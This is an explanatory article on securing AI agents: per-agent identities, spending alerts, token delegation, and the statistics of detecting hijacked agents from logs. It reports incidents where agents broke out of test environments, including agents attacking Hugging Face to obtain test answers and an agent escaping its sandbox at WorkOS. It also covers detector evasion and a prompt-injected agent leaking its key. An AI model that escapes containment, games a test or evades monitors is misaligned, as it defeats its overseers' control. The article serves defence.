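The shared log shows 51 pull requests in a day from an account that normally opens about 50. If requests are independent random events, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. On 46% of ordinary days the count would be at least 51, so nobody would investigate. Even an alert set at 71, three standard deviations above the average, would let an intruder add about 20 requests on a typical day without triggering it.

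If each agent has its own identity, the same event appears in the invoice agent's log as its first pull request. A simple rule that flags any operation an agent has never performed before would catch it.

If an outsider instead hijacks the coding agent and has it open a harmful pull request, its own log will look as normal as the shared one, because the agent opens pull requests all day.

| What happened | Log of the shared key | Log of the agent's own identity |
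|---|---|---|
| The coding agent opens its usual requests | Routine | Routine |
| The hijacked invoice agent opens a request | Routine | First request ever |
| The hijacked coding agent opens a harmful request | Routine | Routine |

Separate identities therefore reveal a hijacked agent only when it does something that this particular agent doesn't normally do.

### How much a log entry is worth as evidence

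A likelihood ratio makes this more precise. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is if the agent is compromised with how probable it is if the agent is healthy:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if compromised) ÷ P(evidence if healthy)

odds of compromise after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an invoice agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised on any given day. If compromised, it opens a pull request on one day in five. If healthy, it does so on one day in 500, perhaps because someone has given it a new job. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.002, or 100. A pull request therefore raises the odds of compromise from 1:999 to about 100:999. That is a probability of 9%, which is well short of proof but high enough to justify a phone call to check.

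The coding agent would almost certainly have opened a pull request today whether or not it had been hijacked, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of hijacking stays at 1 in 1,000. Likewise, any field that would be the same in both cases, such as a valid token or the correct agent name, is no evidence about hijacking, however securely the service checked it.

(The numbers are invented, but the conclusion about the coding agent doesn't depend on them.)

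A separate identity lets the owner compare an event with one agent's usual behaviour instead of that of all ten. Pull requests are common across the ten agents but very rare for the invoice agent, so a pull request is much stronger evidence of compromise when the log shows that the invoice agent opened it. The owner therefore gains more when each agent has a narrow job. A general assistant that writes code, pays invoices and answers email has hardly any behaviour that would look out of place, even with its own identity.

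Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ran into the opposite problem when trying to detect AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programs. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. In a small test on one workstation, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

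Identity solved that problem because an agent and its twin connect to different services. But a hijacked coding agent has the same name, key and server as a healthy one, so an investigator has to look at what the agent did, in more detail than a count of pull requests. It might help to know which files the agent changed, or whether anyone had asked for the change. GitHub can list the files, but only the owner is likely to know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

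The owner's records can also help reveal a stolen key. If GitHub's log shows a pull request that none of the company's agents recorded making, someone else probably has the key. A healthy agent should almost never produce such a mismatch, so the likelihood ratio is very high. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend having several independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against system logs. A shared key makes the comparison harder because the company has to combine ten agents' records before it can tell that an entry is missing.

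### A scenario from the six agencies

The agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, includes a hypothetical scenario about an agent whose logs look fine.

An organisation has an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when first deploying it. Over time, other agents come to trust the agent's decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without setting off any alerts. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

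A separate identity wouldn't necessarily have exposed this attacker, although the guidance lists weak identity controls among the causes. The procurement agent's job is to approve payments, so its own log would show one more approval. To notice the fraud, someone would have to check the payment against something outside the log, such as an order that a staff member remembers placing.

The agencies also warn that detection software trained on normal behaviour won't react to an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity for normal-looking actions until a confirmed anomaly appears. Some of an attacker's activity may never reach the agent's records, since tools can operate outside the area that the owner monitors.

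In another of the guidance's scenarios, several agents work together to approve a payment, the result is wrong, and the error is hard to trace. One agent plans, one looks up information and one carries out the transaction, and each may have its own identity and log. The payment system correctly records which agent sent the money, but the mistake may have begun with the agent that looked up the account number. To find out, an investigator has to piece together several partial logs, which the agencies note can be very large and repetitive.

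### How many companies share accounts between agents?

The most detailed figures come from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. It received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how organisations represent an agent's identity when it acts:

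| Identity that agents use | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations gave more than one. The 43% is the share of organisations that use shared accounts for at least some agents, not the share of agents that use them. A workload identity belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. A single application can run several agents, so a workload identity may not separate one agent from another.

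When an agent uses an employee's identity, the log can't show whether the employee or the agent took a given action. The employee's own work also widens the range of behaviour that looks normal for the account.

In the survey, 32% of organisations could distinguish what agents do from what people do "very clearly". The report's summary describes the other 68% as unable to clearly distinguish them, and this is the survey's best-known finding. It overstates the result, because an organisation that can usually tell the difference after some checking would count towards the 68%.

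The same respondents were more positive about tracing, with 69% agreeing that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. Both results can be true because a team that can't identify an action at a glance may still be able to trace it after an afternoon of searching several logs. Only 25% agreed strongly, though, which is close to the 32% who can tell agents from people very clearly. Perhaps a quarter to a third of these organisations are confident about attribution, and many of the rest think they could probably trace an action if they had to.

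An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, from September and October 2025, supports this. Strata Identity (2026), which commissioned the survey and sells identity products, reports that 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments, and that 44% relied on static API keys for agents. Only 21% kept an up-to-date inventory of the agents they were running, and an organisation can't compare an agent with its usual behaviour if it doesn't know the agent exists.

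Neither survey's highlighted results cover whether organisations could tell a hijacked agent from a healthy one. An organisation that traces every action to the right agent and employee would score perfectly on these surveys' highlighted questions and could still miss the hijacked coding agent.

### Can software recognise a hijacked agent by what it does?

Several research groups have built detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag sessions that look hijacked. The published results are often impressive, but they come from tests in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. In a real company the share is probably much smaller.

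This matters because of false alarms. The precision of a detector is the share of its alerts that are correct. If π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, TPR is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of healthy sessions that it flags by mistake, then:

precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained looks at which tools an agent calls and at features such as session length. It flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of healthy ones. In 1,000 sessions with a 2% attack rate, it would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions and about 188 of the 980 healthy ones. An analyst would have to read 203 sessions to find the 15, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only one session in 1,000 is hijacked, about one alert in 250 is correct.

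At a 2% attack rate, there are 49 benign cases for every hijacking, so an alert is more likely to be right than wrong only if the detector's true positive rate is more than 49 times its false positive rate. Most of the detectors in the study fell well short of that.

| Detector and test data | Hijacked sessions flagged | Healthy sessions flagged | Likelihood ratio | False alerts per true one, at 2% |
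|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and behaviour, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 4 | 12 |
| Sequence of calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 15 | 3 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 4 | 13 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 3 | 18 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 5 | 9 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 23 | 2 |

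AgentDrift is a collection of synthetic sessions, while the researchers took recorded runs of real models from the AgentDojo benchmark. Unlike the trained detectors, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the original request and the agent's steps so far, and has it judge whether the latest step serves some aim other than the user's. This is close to testing directly whether the agent is acting for its owner. Because the check needs the user's request, an owner can run it but a service that receives only the agent's calls can't.

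AlignmentCheck with Claude gave two false alerts per true one on AgentDojo, which a security team could probably tolerate, but 18 per true one on AgentDrift. Part of the reason may be that 27% of the healthy AgentDrift sessions in this test were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The detector in the table's first row would have a precision of 11.7% if every healthy session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

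One detector in the study, which read the full text of each session, did far better on AgentDrift than those in the table and made no false alerts. But on AgentDojo, it was barely better than guessing at which of two sessions was the hijacked one. It had learned the wording of the synthetic data it was trained on. For example, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which needs no such training, worked on both datasets.

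Detectors that learn from past behaviour also struggle when an agent's tools change. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, so the detector in the first row of the table recognised none of them. Its false alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. An owner who regularly gives agents new tools may therefore have to retrain such a detector often. An attacker may also be able to influence what a detector measures. When the researchers changed one feature that an attacker controls, the same detector's success rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, although they didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have fooled an agent.

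*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless sessions. With attacks in 2% of sessions, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct, even if it caught every attack. The paper also describes MindGuard, which detects poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99% but has to read the model's internal attention weights. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't see those weights.

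All of this concerns detecting hijacked sessions after they have finished. Abbasi and colleagues scored complete records, so a correct alert would reach the owner only after the agent had sent the money.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Weak signals can be useful in combination. If two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two alerts with a ratio of 7 each are together worth 49. (They often aren't independent. A new software release can set off several alerts at once for one innocent reason.)

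The best-known intrusion by AI agents so far was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and obtained several credentials that its services used. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it discovered the compromise by correlating security signals, which it sorts with language models. Its analysts then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

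So Hugging Face knew the activity was hostile and knew in great detail what the intruder had done, but it didn't know who was behind it. It couldn't tell which model the agents ran on, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one. It was still able to revoke the affected credentials.

On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were running on its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and no outsider had hijacked them.

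Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was also affected. On July 19, OpenAI found signs of an attack in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. Each had logs of its own part of the activity, but neither could identify the operator from those logs alone.

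The number of agents was also unclear at first. Hugging Face had described a single agent system, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number at roughly 700.

This case shows that defenders can recognise hostile activity without knowing whose agents are responsible, but the activity was unusually noisy. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it from July 9 to July 13 and reports about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Thousands of failed attempts are strong evidence of hostile activity, because a healthy service rarely fails so often. Even so, the activity lasted about four days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

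SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person. That would help against another intrusion on this scale, but it would be less useful against the attacker in the procurement scenario, who could approve one payment during working hours and leave a single successful entry in the log.

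## Who pays when an agent or its keys are misused to run up a bill?

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly charge developers by usage and bill the account that owns the key. A stranger who gets hold of an agent's key can therefore run up a large bill for its owner, even if the key only gives access to a model and can't be used to make payments or open customer files. Sometimes the invoice is the first sign of the misuse.

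### How a bill grows

Providers measure usage in tokens, which here means short pieces of text rather than credentials. They usually charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes:

cost of a call = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

An agent may make hundreds of calls in one job. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program typically sends it the whole history of the job each time. If every step adds *k* tokens to that history, a job of *n* steps uses:

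input tokens = *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the input price is $3 per million. A job of 100 steps then costs about $30 in input, and a job of 200 steps costs about $121. Twice as many steps cost four times as much. (Real bills usually grow more slowly, because providers give discounts on repeated text and many agents shorten long histories.)

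A bill can grow unexpectedly because a thief uses the agent's key, an outsider sends the agent input that makes it do a lot of work, or the agent repeats itself by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call sending such input a sponge attack. The attacker may gain nothing except the owner's loss. An agent that anyone can message is an easy target because every message costs its owner money.

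The agencies also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a mistake has a similar effect. A small flaw in how several agents are coordinated makes them plan the same work repeatedly and hand each other unclear subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until they strain the system.

| Cause | What the agent's own records show | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Often nothing, as the thief doesn't need the agent | Cancelling the key |
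| Sponge attack | Unusually long or expensive jobs | A limit on the steps or cost of each job |
| Runaway loop | The same steps again and again | The same limit, or switching the agent off |

A programmer can limit an agent to, say, 50 steps, which helps against both sponge attacks and loops but not against a thief who sends requests straight to the provider.

The 2026 bills described below all came from stolen or leaked keys. Agents stuck in loops may run up bills just as often, but companies have little reason to announce their own agents' mistakes.

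### What stolen keys have cost

Security writers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. A thief can use the model or sell access to others at a discount. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by Unit 42, a security research group, that criminals feed stolen keys into grey-market resale services within minutes. One victim accrued nearly $1 million in charges before containing the misuse.

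The best-documented case also involved an agent that revealed its key. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that in March one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a METR key. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login requirement. An attacker found the machine, got an agent to reveal the key and used it for three weeks.

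The usage was worth about $600,000. METR didn't pay for it, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. The developer in effect lost computing capacity that it could have used for something else.

METR missed around $29,000 a day in usage partly because it often runs very large tests, so heavy use was only weak evidence of theft. Its staff were also used to seeing errors about rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can send requests, and many of those errors were spurious. No invoice arrived because the credits were free, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

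A small company may notice misuse sooner than a large one and be hurt more by the bill. In February, someone obtained a Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico and used it to run Google's Gemini models. Their company's bill, normally $180 a month, rose to about $82,000 in two days, according to Maruccia in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The developers tried to negotiate, but said Google had not offered to reduce the charge.

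A smaller case appears in a post on Google's developer forum, *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*. The user had put a key in the part of an app that runs on customers' devices, where other people could find it. In one day, someone used the key to make about 100,000 successful requests and about 1.25 million failed ones. The account had barely used Gemini in the previous month. The user asked Google for a refund.

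Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google's threat researchers and its incident response firm, Mandiant, found cases where fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day.

| Case | Cost | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | $1,200 |
| Developers in Mexico | About $82,000 | Two days | $1,700 |
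| Some cases seen by Mandiant and Google | Over $100,000 | One day | Over $4,200 |
| Forum user | About $2,200 | One day | $90 |

These cases don't show what a typical stolen key costs, because journalists tend to report large bills and a company is more likely to hire investigators after losing $100,000 than after losing $100.

### The breaches of October and November

In autumn 2026, thieves broke into several companies that store keys for developers. One was OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent and runs an optional service called Console. A team can save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console so that its members can use the models without seeing the key. On the night of October 16, an intruder reached one of OpenCode's older systems. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach affected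 1.4% of Console users and that OpenCode told them to cancel their keys.

Some users said they had already lost money. One reported $281 of unauthorised use at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, another reported losing $1,700, and a third claimed $400. A fourth reported about €200 of Google usage, after which the project was suspended. These are the users' own figures, and OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone copied or used a key.

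Console's budgets couldn't have limited these losses, because they count only requests that pass through Console, and a thief with a copy of the key can send requests directly to the provider. Deleting the key from Console doesn't cancel it at the provider.

OpenCode connected the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". In distillation, a developer collects huge numbers of answers from one model to train another. OpenCode didn't explain the connection, but distillation would give a thief a reason to want many keys.

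Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told its customers on October 30 to replace all their secrets. It later said that users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on its platform. According to the company's timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), a security alert arrived at 11:43, an engineer looked at it a minute later, and the first patch followed at 12:02. But a patch doesn't cancel keys that a thief has already copied. Northflank hadn't said how many customers the breach affected or given a figure for their losses.

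The security company Wiz counted at least nine incidents at AI development platforms in October, including those at OpenCode and Northflank. It hasn't confirmed that the same people were responsible for all nine. In two cases that Wiz investigated, thieves used companies' credentials to make about 2.5 million calls to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The calls cost about $100,000 in total, or about 4 cents each. A single call at that price looks harmless, so the account owner has to watch total spending.

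*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers the three companies together in a discussion of stolen AI access tokens and AI-assisted hacking. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, lost secrets of the kind that could be used to run up a bill. Its technical chief, Allam (2026), wrote in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations. He didn't report any misuse of AI keys or any charges.

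WorkOS, which provides login systems, reported in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that a security researcher's AI agent escaped from its test environment and got into an internal sales tool through a weak credential. The agent took contact details and records of conversations with customers. WorkOS found that the incident affected only sales and support data, so it isn't a case of stolen model access. But an employee discovered it, five days after the agent first got in, by noticing unusually high usage of a connected system.

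### Did victims pay for a hacking campaign?

On November 30, the security company CloudSEK described a campaign in which an attacker stole secrets from servers through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. The headline of CloudSEK's *React2Keys* gives a total of more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. The attacker's tools estimated how much money each stolen credential was worth and tested the most valuable first.

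*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that victims had paid for most of the campaign. CloudSEK's findings make this plausible. According to *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (IntelFusions, 2026), the attacker stole login tokens for Claude Code and ran models on the victims' subscriptions. The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to search for more servers to attack. CloudSEK had better evidence than victims' complaints because it worked partly from the attacker's own files, including a log of 1.9 million lines.

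IntelFusions gives neither the total bill nor the share that victims paid, though, so "most" is hard to check. Victims who pay for cloud computing by the hour get a larger bill, while those with a fixed-price subscription may instead run out of usage early.

A company can be billed for AI services it has never used if an attacker steals one of its cloud credentials with wide permissions. If a stolen AWS account had no access to Anthropic's models, the attacker's software applied for access in the victim's name.

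### How much does an early alert save?

Suppose ten agents share a key and each normally spends $50 a day, for a total of $500 a day. At the start of one day, someone begins misusing one of the agents at a cost of $200 an hour.

The owner has set an alert at $1,000 a day, twice the normal total. The ten agents together normally spend $20.83 an hour, and the misuse raises that to $220.83. The alert goes off after about 4.5 hours, by which time the misuse has cost $906.

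Now suppose the owner can see each agent's spending separately and sets an alert at $100, again twice the normal amount. The affected agent is spending $202.08 an hour, so its alert goes off after about 30 minutes, when the misuse has cost $99.

In general, if *A* is the alert level, *b* the normal spending per hour, *m* the misuse per hour and *d* the delay before anyone acts, then:

cost of misuse = *m* × (*A* ÷ (*b* + *m*) + *d*)

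The delay includes the time the provider takes to update its figures and the time the owner takes to read the alert and respond. In this example, each hour of delay adds $200.

| Delay | Alert at $1,000 on the shared total | Alert at $100 on the affected agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $906 | $99 |
| 1 hour | $1,106 | $299 |
| 8 hours | $2,506 | $1,699 |

The shared alert allows about nine times as much misuse as the agent's own alert if someone responds immediately, but only about 1.5 times as much if the response takes eight hours. At $1,700 an hour, the average in the Mexican case, an eight-hour delay would add $13,600 under either alert. An owner whose alerts arrive overnight may therefore gain more from having someone respond to them than from lowering the alert thresholds.

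The comparison also slightly understates how well a shared alert can work. The total spending of ten agents varies proportionally less than the spending of one, because busy days for some agents offset quiet days for others. If each agent's daily spending has a standard deviation of $20 and the agents vary independently, $100 is 2.5 standard deviations above one agent's average. Setting the shared alert 2.5 standard deviations above the average total would put it at about $658. It would then go off after three hours and $596 of misuse, still six times as much as $99.

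A thief can avoid either alert by spending slowly. On an average day, the $1,000 alert leaves room for almost $500 of misuse and the $100 alert for almost $50. Over a 30-day month, that adds up to nearly $15,000 under the first alert or nearly $1,500 under the second.

A spending alert for each agent can detect misuse of a stolen key only if each agent has its own key. If ten agents share a key, the company can still record what each agent spends, but the thief's requests won't appear in those records. The provider will count them only in the total for the shared key.

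### What do the providers' terms say?

The major providers' contracts generally make the customer responsible. In 2025, AWS's customer agreement held customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they had authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. Google Cloud's terms made customers responsible for any use of their accounts, and OpenAI's business terms made them responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for the fees their accounts incurred.

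None of these contracts offered anything like the $50 limit that protects a US credit card holder from unauthorised charges. A provider can waive a bill as a favour, but the customer has no right to expect it unless the provider was itself at fault. If another company leaked the key, as Northflank may have done, the customer could try to recover the money from that company, but hosting companies' terms often limit how much they owe.

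Contracts that put the loss on the customer make spending controls more important, and these varied more than the liability terms. In 2025, the main ones worked as follows:

| Provider | What the control covered | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | An account, a service or resources with a chosen label | AWS sent an alert; the customer could also have it restrict permissions or stop certain machines |
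| Google Cloud | A billing account, project or service | Google sent an alert, and usage continued unless the customer had built an automatic shut-off |
| OpenAI | A project | OpenAI sent an alert, and requests continued |
| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace, which is a group of keys | Anthropic refused further requests |

None of these controls applied to a single key. At OpenAI or Anthropic, an owner could get nearly the same effect as per-key controls by giving each agent its own project or workspace with one key. Both companies also sold prepaid credit. With automatic top-ups turned off, a thief could spend little more than the remaining balance.

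Alerts could also arrive late. AWS updated the figures behind its budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. At $200 an hour, a thief could spend $1,600 to $2,400 between updates. That is more than the thief in the example could have spent before the shared alert went off, if it had worked instantly. Providers change these controls often, so an owner needs to check whether a "limit" stops requests or only sends an email.

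A limit that stops requests also stops legitimate work. If ten agents share a daily limit of $1,000, a thief who uses it up by noon shuts down all ten until the next day. Someone who only wants to disrupt the company could do this on purpose with a sponge attack. If each agent had its own limit, the company would lose only one agent for the day.

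## What does giving each agent its own identity change?

The simplest way to separate ten agents is to give each one its own API key. The owner can then see which agent made a request, limit each agent's spending and cancel one key without stopping the other nine. But an API key is still a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy from anywhere. The service that accepts the key also can't tell whom the agent was working for.

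Engineers can address both problems with a stronger form of per-agent identity. The agent proves what it is, then receives a token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. Most of the standards involved are older than today's agents.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Maria asks her company's expense agent whether the company has paid her last claim. To answer, the agent has to read a record in the expenses service.

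The agent's software first has to prove what it is. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a system for giving identities to workloads, or running programs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work for an agent. When the program starts, a component gathers facts about it, such as where it is running and under which platform account. An issuer checks these facts, a step called attestation. It then gives the program a unique name and a short-lived certificate with a matching private key, so nobody has to paste a long-lived secret into a settings file. The program can sign messages with the private key, and others can check the signatures against the certificate.

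Next, the agent needs Maria's authority. It sends a token from Maria's login, along with proof of its own identity, to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. If company policy lets this agent act for Maria, the server returns a new token for the expenses service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this procedure and two possible outcomes. In delegation, the new token identifies both Maria and the agent. In impersonation, it identifies only Maria, and the service can't tell the agent from her. The standard allows either, but a request that leaves out the agent's own token can only produce impersonation. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that attribute the agent's actions to Maria.

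The server then binds the token to the agent so that nobody else can use a copy. One method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. This can fail when a proxy sits between the agent and the service, because the proxy ends the agent's connection and opens its own. The other method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), avoids this by having the agent sign a short statement for each request. The service checks the signature against a key fingerprint in the token.

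Finally, the token expires. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the exchanged token lasts 60 seconds, and in another it lasts an hour.

### What the token contains

A simplified version of the agent's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" },
  "aud": "expenses-service",
  "scope": "claims:read",
  "exp": "14:05",
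  "jti": "token-8841",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the expense agent's key"
}
```

The authorisation server signs the whole token, so nobody can alter a field without invalidating the signature.

| Field | Meaning | What a service can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The server that issued the token | Refuse tokens from servers it doesn't trust |
| sub | The person whose authority the agent is using | Log the person, and refuse anything Maria may not do herself |
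| act | The agent that is acting | Log the agent, and cut off this agent alone |
| aud | The service the token is for | Refuse a token meant for another service |
| scope | The permitted operations | Refuse everything except reading claims |
| exp | The expiry time | Refuse the token after 14:05 |
| jti | The token's own number | Revoke this token and no other |
| cnf | The key that the holder must have | Refuse anyone who can't prove they hold it |

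Because the token identifies the person and the agent separately, a service can require both to have permission:

permitted actions = (what the person may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the token's scope covers)

In the Australian Signals Directorate's firewall example, the patching agent had the right to delete logs, but the employee who asked it to didn't. An agent token that identifies the employee would prevent this confused deputy problem, because the firewall could refuse the request regardless of the model's output. It wouldn't help if an administrator's agent read a prompt injection, because the token would then identify someone who is allowed to delete logs.

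Binding a token to a private key should help most when the token leaks as text. Thieves found Dragos's planted AWS keys in prompts, and Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in stolen support requests. A bound token copied from either place would be useless without the private key, which the agent never needs to put in a message. But the service has to check for the key. If it accepts plain bearer tokens, a thief can use the token no matter how the agent proved its identity to get it.

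### Cancelling authority after agents pass it on

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, which exchanges the token it receives for one of its own. The new token's "act" field can list the agents involved, with earlier agents nested inside the current one. Jones and colleagues specify that the current agent is the only one on this list that a service may consider when deciding whether to allow a request. The earlier ones are "informational only". If a compromised planning agent hands a job to an uncompromised payment agent, the payment service can log the planner's name but isn't supposed to refuse the request because of it. The authorisation server has to stop the planner earlier, when the payment agent asks to exchange the token.

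Revocation is also harder in a chain. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, since an owner can refuse to renew a token and, with a single agent, wait at most the token's lifetime for it to expire. But the token exchange standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second.

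Suppose four agents work in a chain, each with a one-hour token, and the owner cancels Maria's authorisation just after the first agent gets its token. The first agent works for almost an hour before passing the job on. The second agent gets a fresh one-hour token, and so on down the chain. If *n* agents each receive a token that lasts for time *L*, then:

longest survival after cancellation ≈ *n* × *L*

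The fourth agent could therefore still be acting almost four hours later. With five-minute tokens, it would have at most 20 minutes. Both figures assume that the authorisation server checks only whether the incoming token is still valid. If the server also allows unlimited exchanges, a compromised agent might keep swapping its token for a fresh one and never lose access. A simple fix is to make each new token expire no later than the one it replaces, which brings the limit back to *L* however long the chain is.

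Sometimes an agent should keep part of its access when a delegation is cancelled. If Maria and a colleague both delegate work to the same reporting agent, cancelling Maria's delegation shouldn't stop the colleague's report. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation still leads to it. They also point out that withdrawing approval may not end the work, for reasons that have little to do with tokens. An agent may have saved a copy of a document it can no longer open, or queued a message that goes out after its owner has withdrawn permission.

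### What frameworks provide by default

Programmers usually build agents with a framework, a library that handles the loop between the model and its tools. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three popular frameworks and the MCP specification for eight protections that would still work if an attacker fully controlled the model's output.

| Protection | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
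|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | No | Partly |
| Delegation that can only narrow authority | No | No |
| Tokens bound to their holder | No | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly |
| Prompt revocation | No | Partly |
| A complete log that reveals tampering | No | No |
| Permission decisions made outside the model | No | Partly |

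The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. They note that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. A developer can add all of these protections, so the table describes what happens without them. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit of LangGraph and two other toolkits, which found that none of them checks each call's arguments against a permission rule by default.

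The ratings for MCP are less certain than the others because the paper contradicts them on three of the eight protections. Elsewhere in it, Dantuluri and Sundi rate what MCP and eight other standards are capable of, and they give MCP no credit for replacing keys or for revocation but partial credit for logging.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) limits where a stolen token can be used. An agent's software must specify which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass on those it receives. A thief who copies a token can therefore use it at only one server. It still works there as a bearer token, though, because the specification doesn't require callers to prove they are its rightful holder.

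MCP also lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more. If a token's scope doesn't cover an operation, the server replies with the scopes the agent needs, and the agent's software requests a new token. The new request should include the old scopes so that the agent doesn't lose access it may need again. This avoids repeated logins, but the scope grows during a long job and doesn't shrink when a step is finished.

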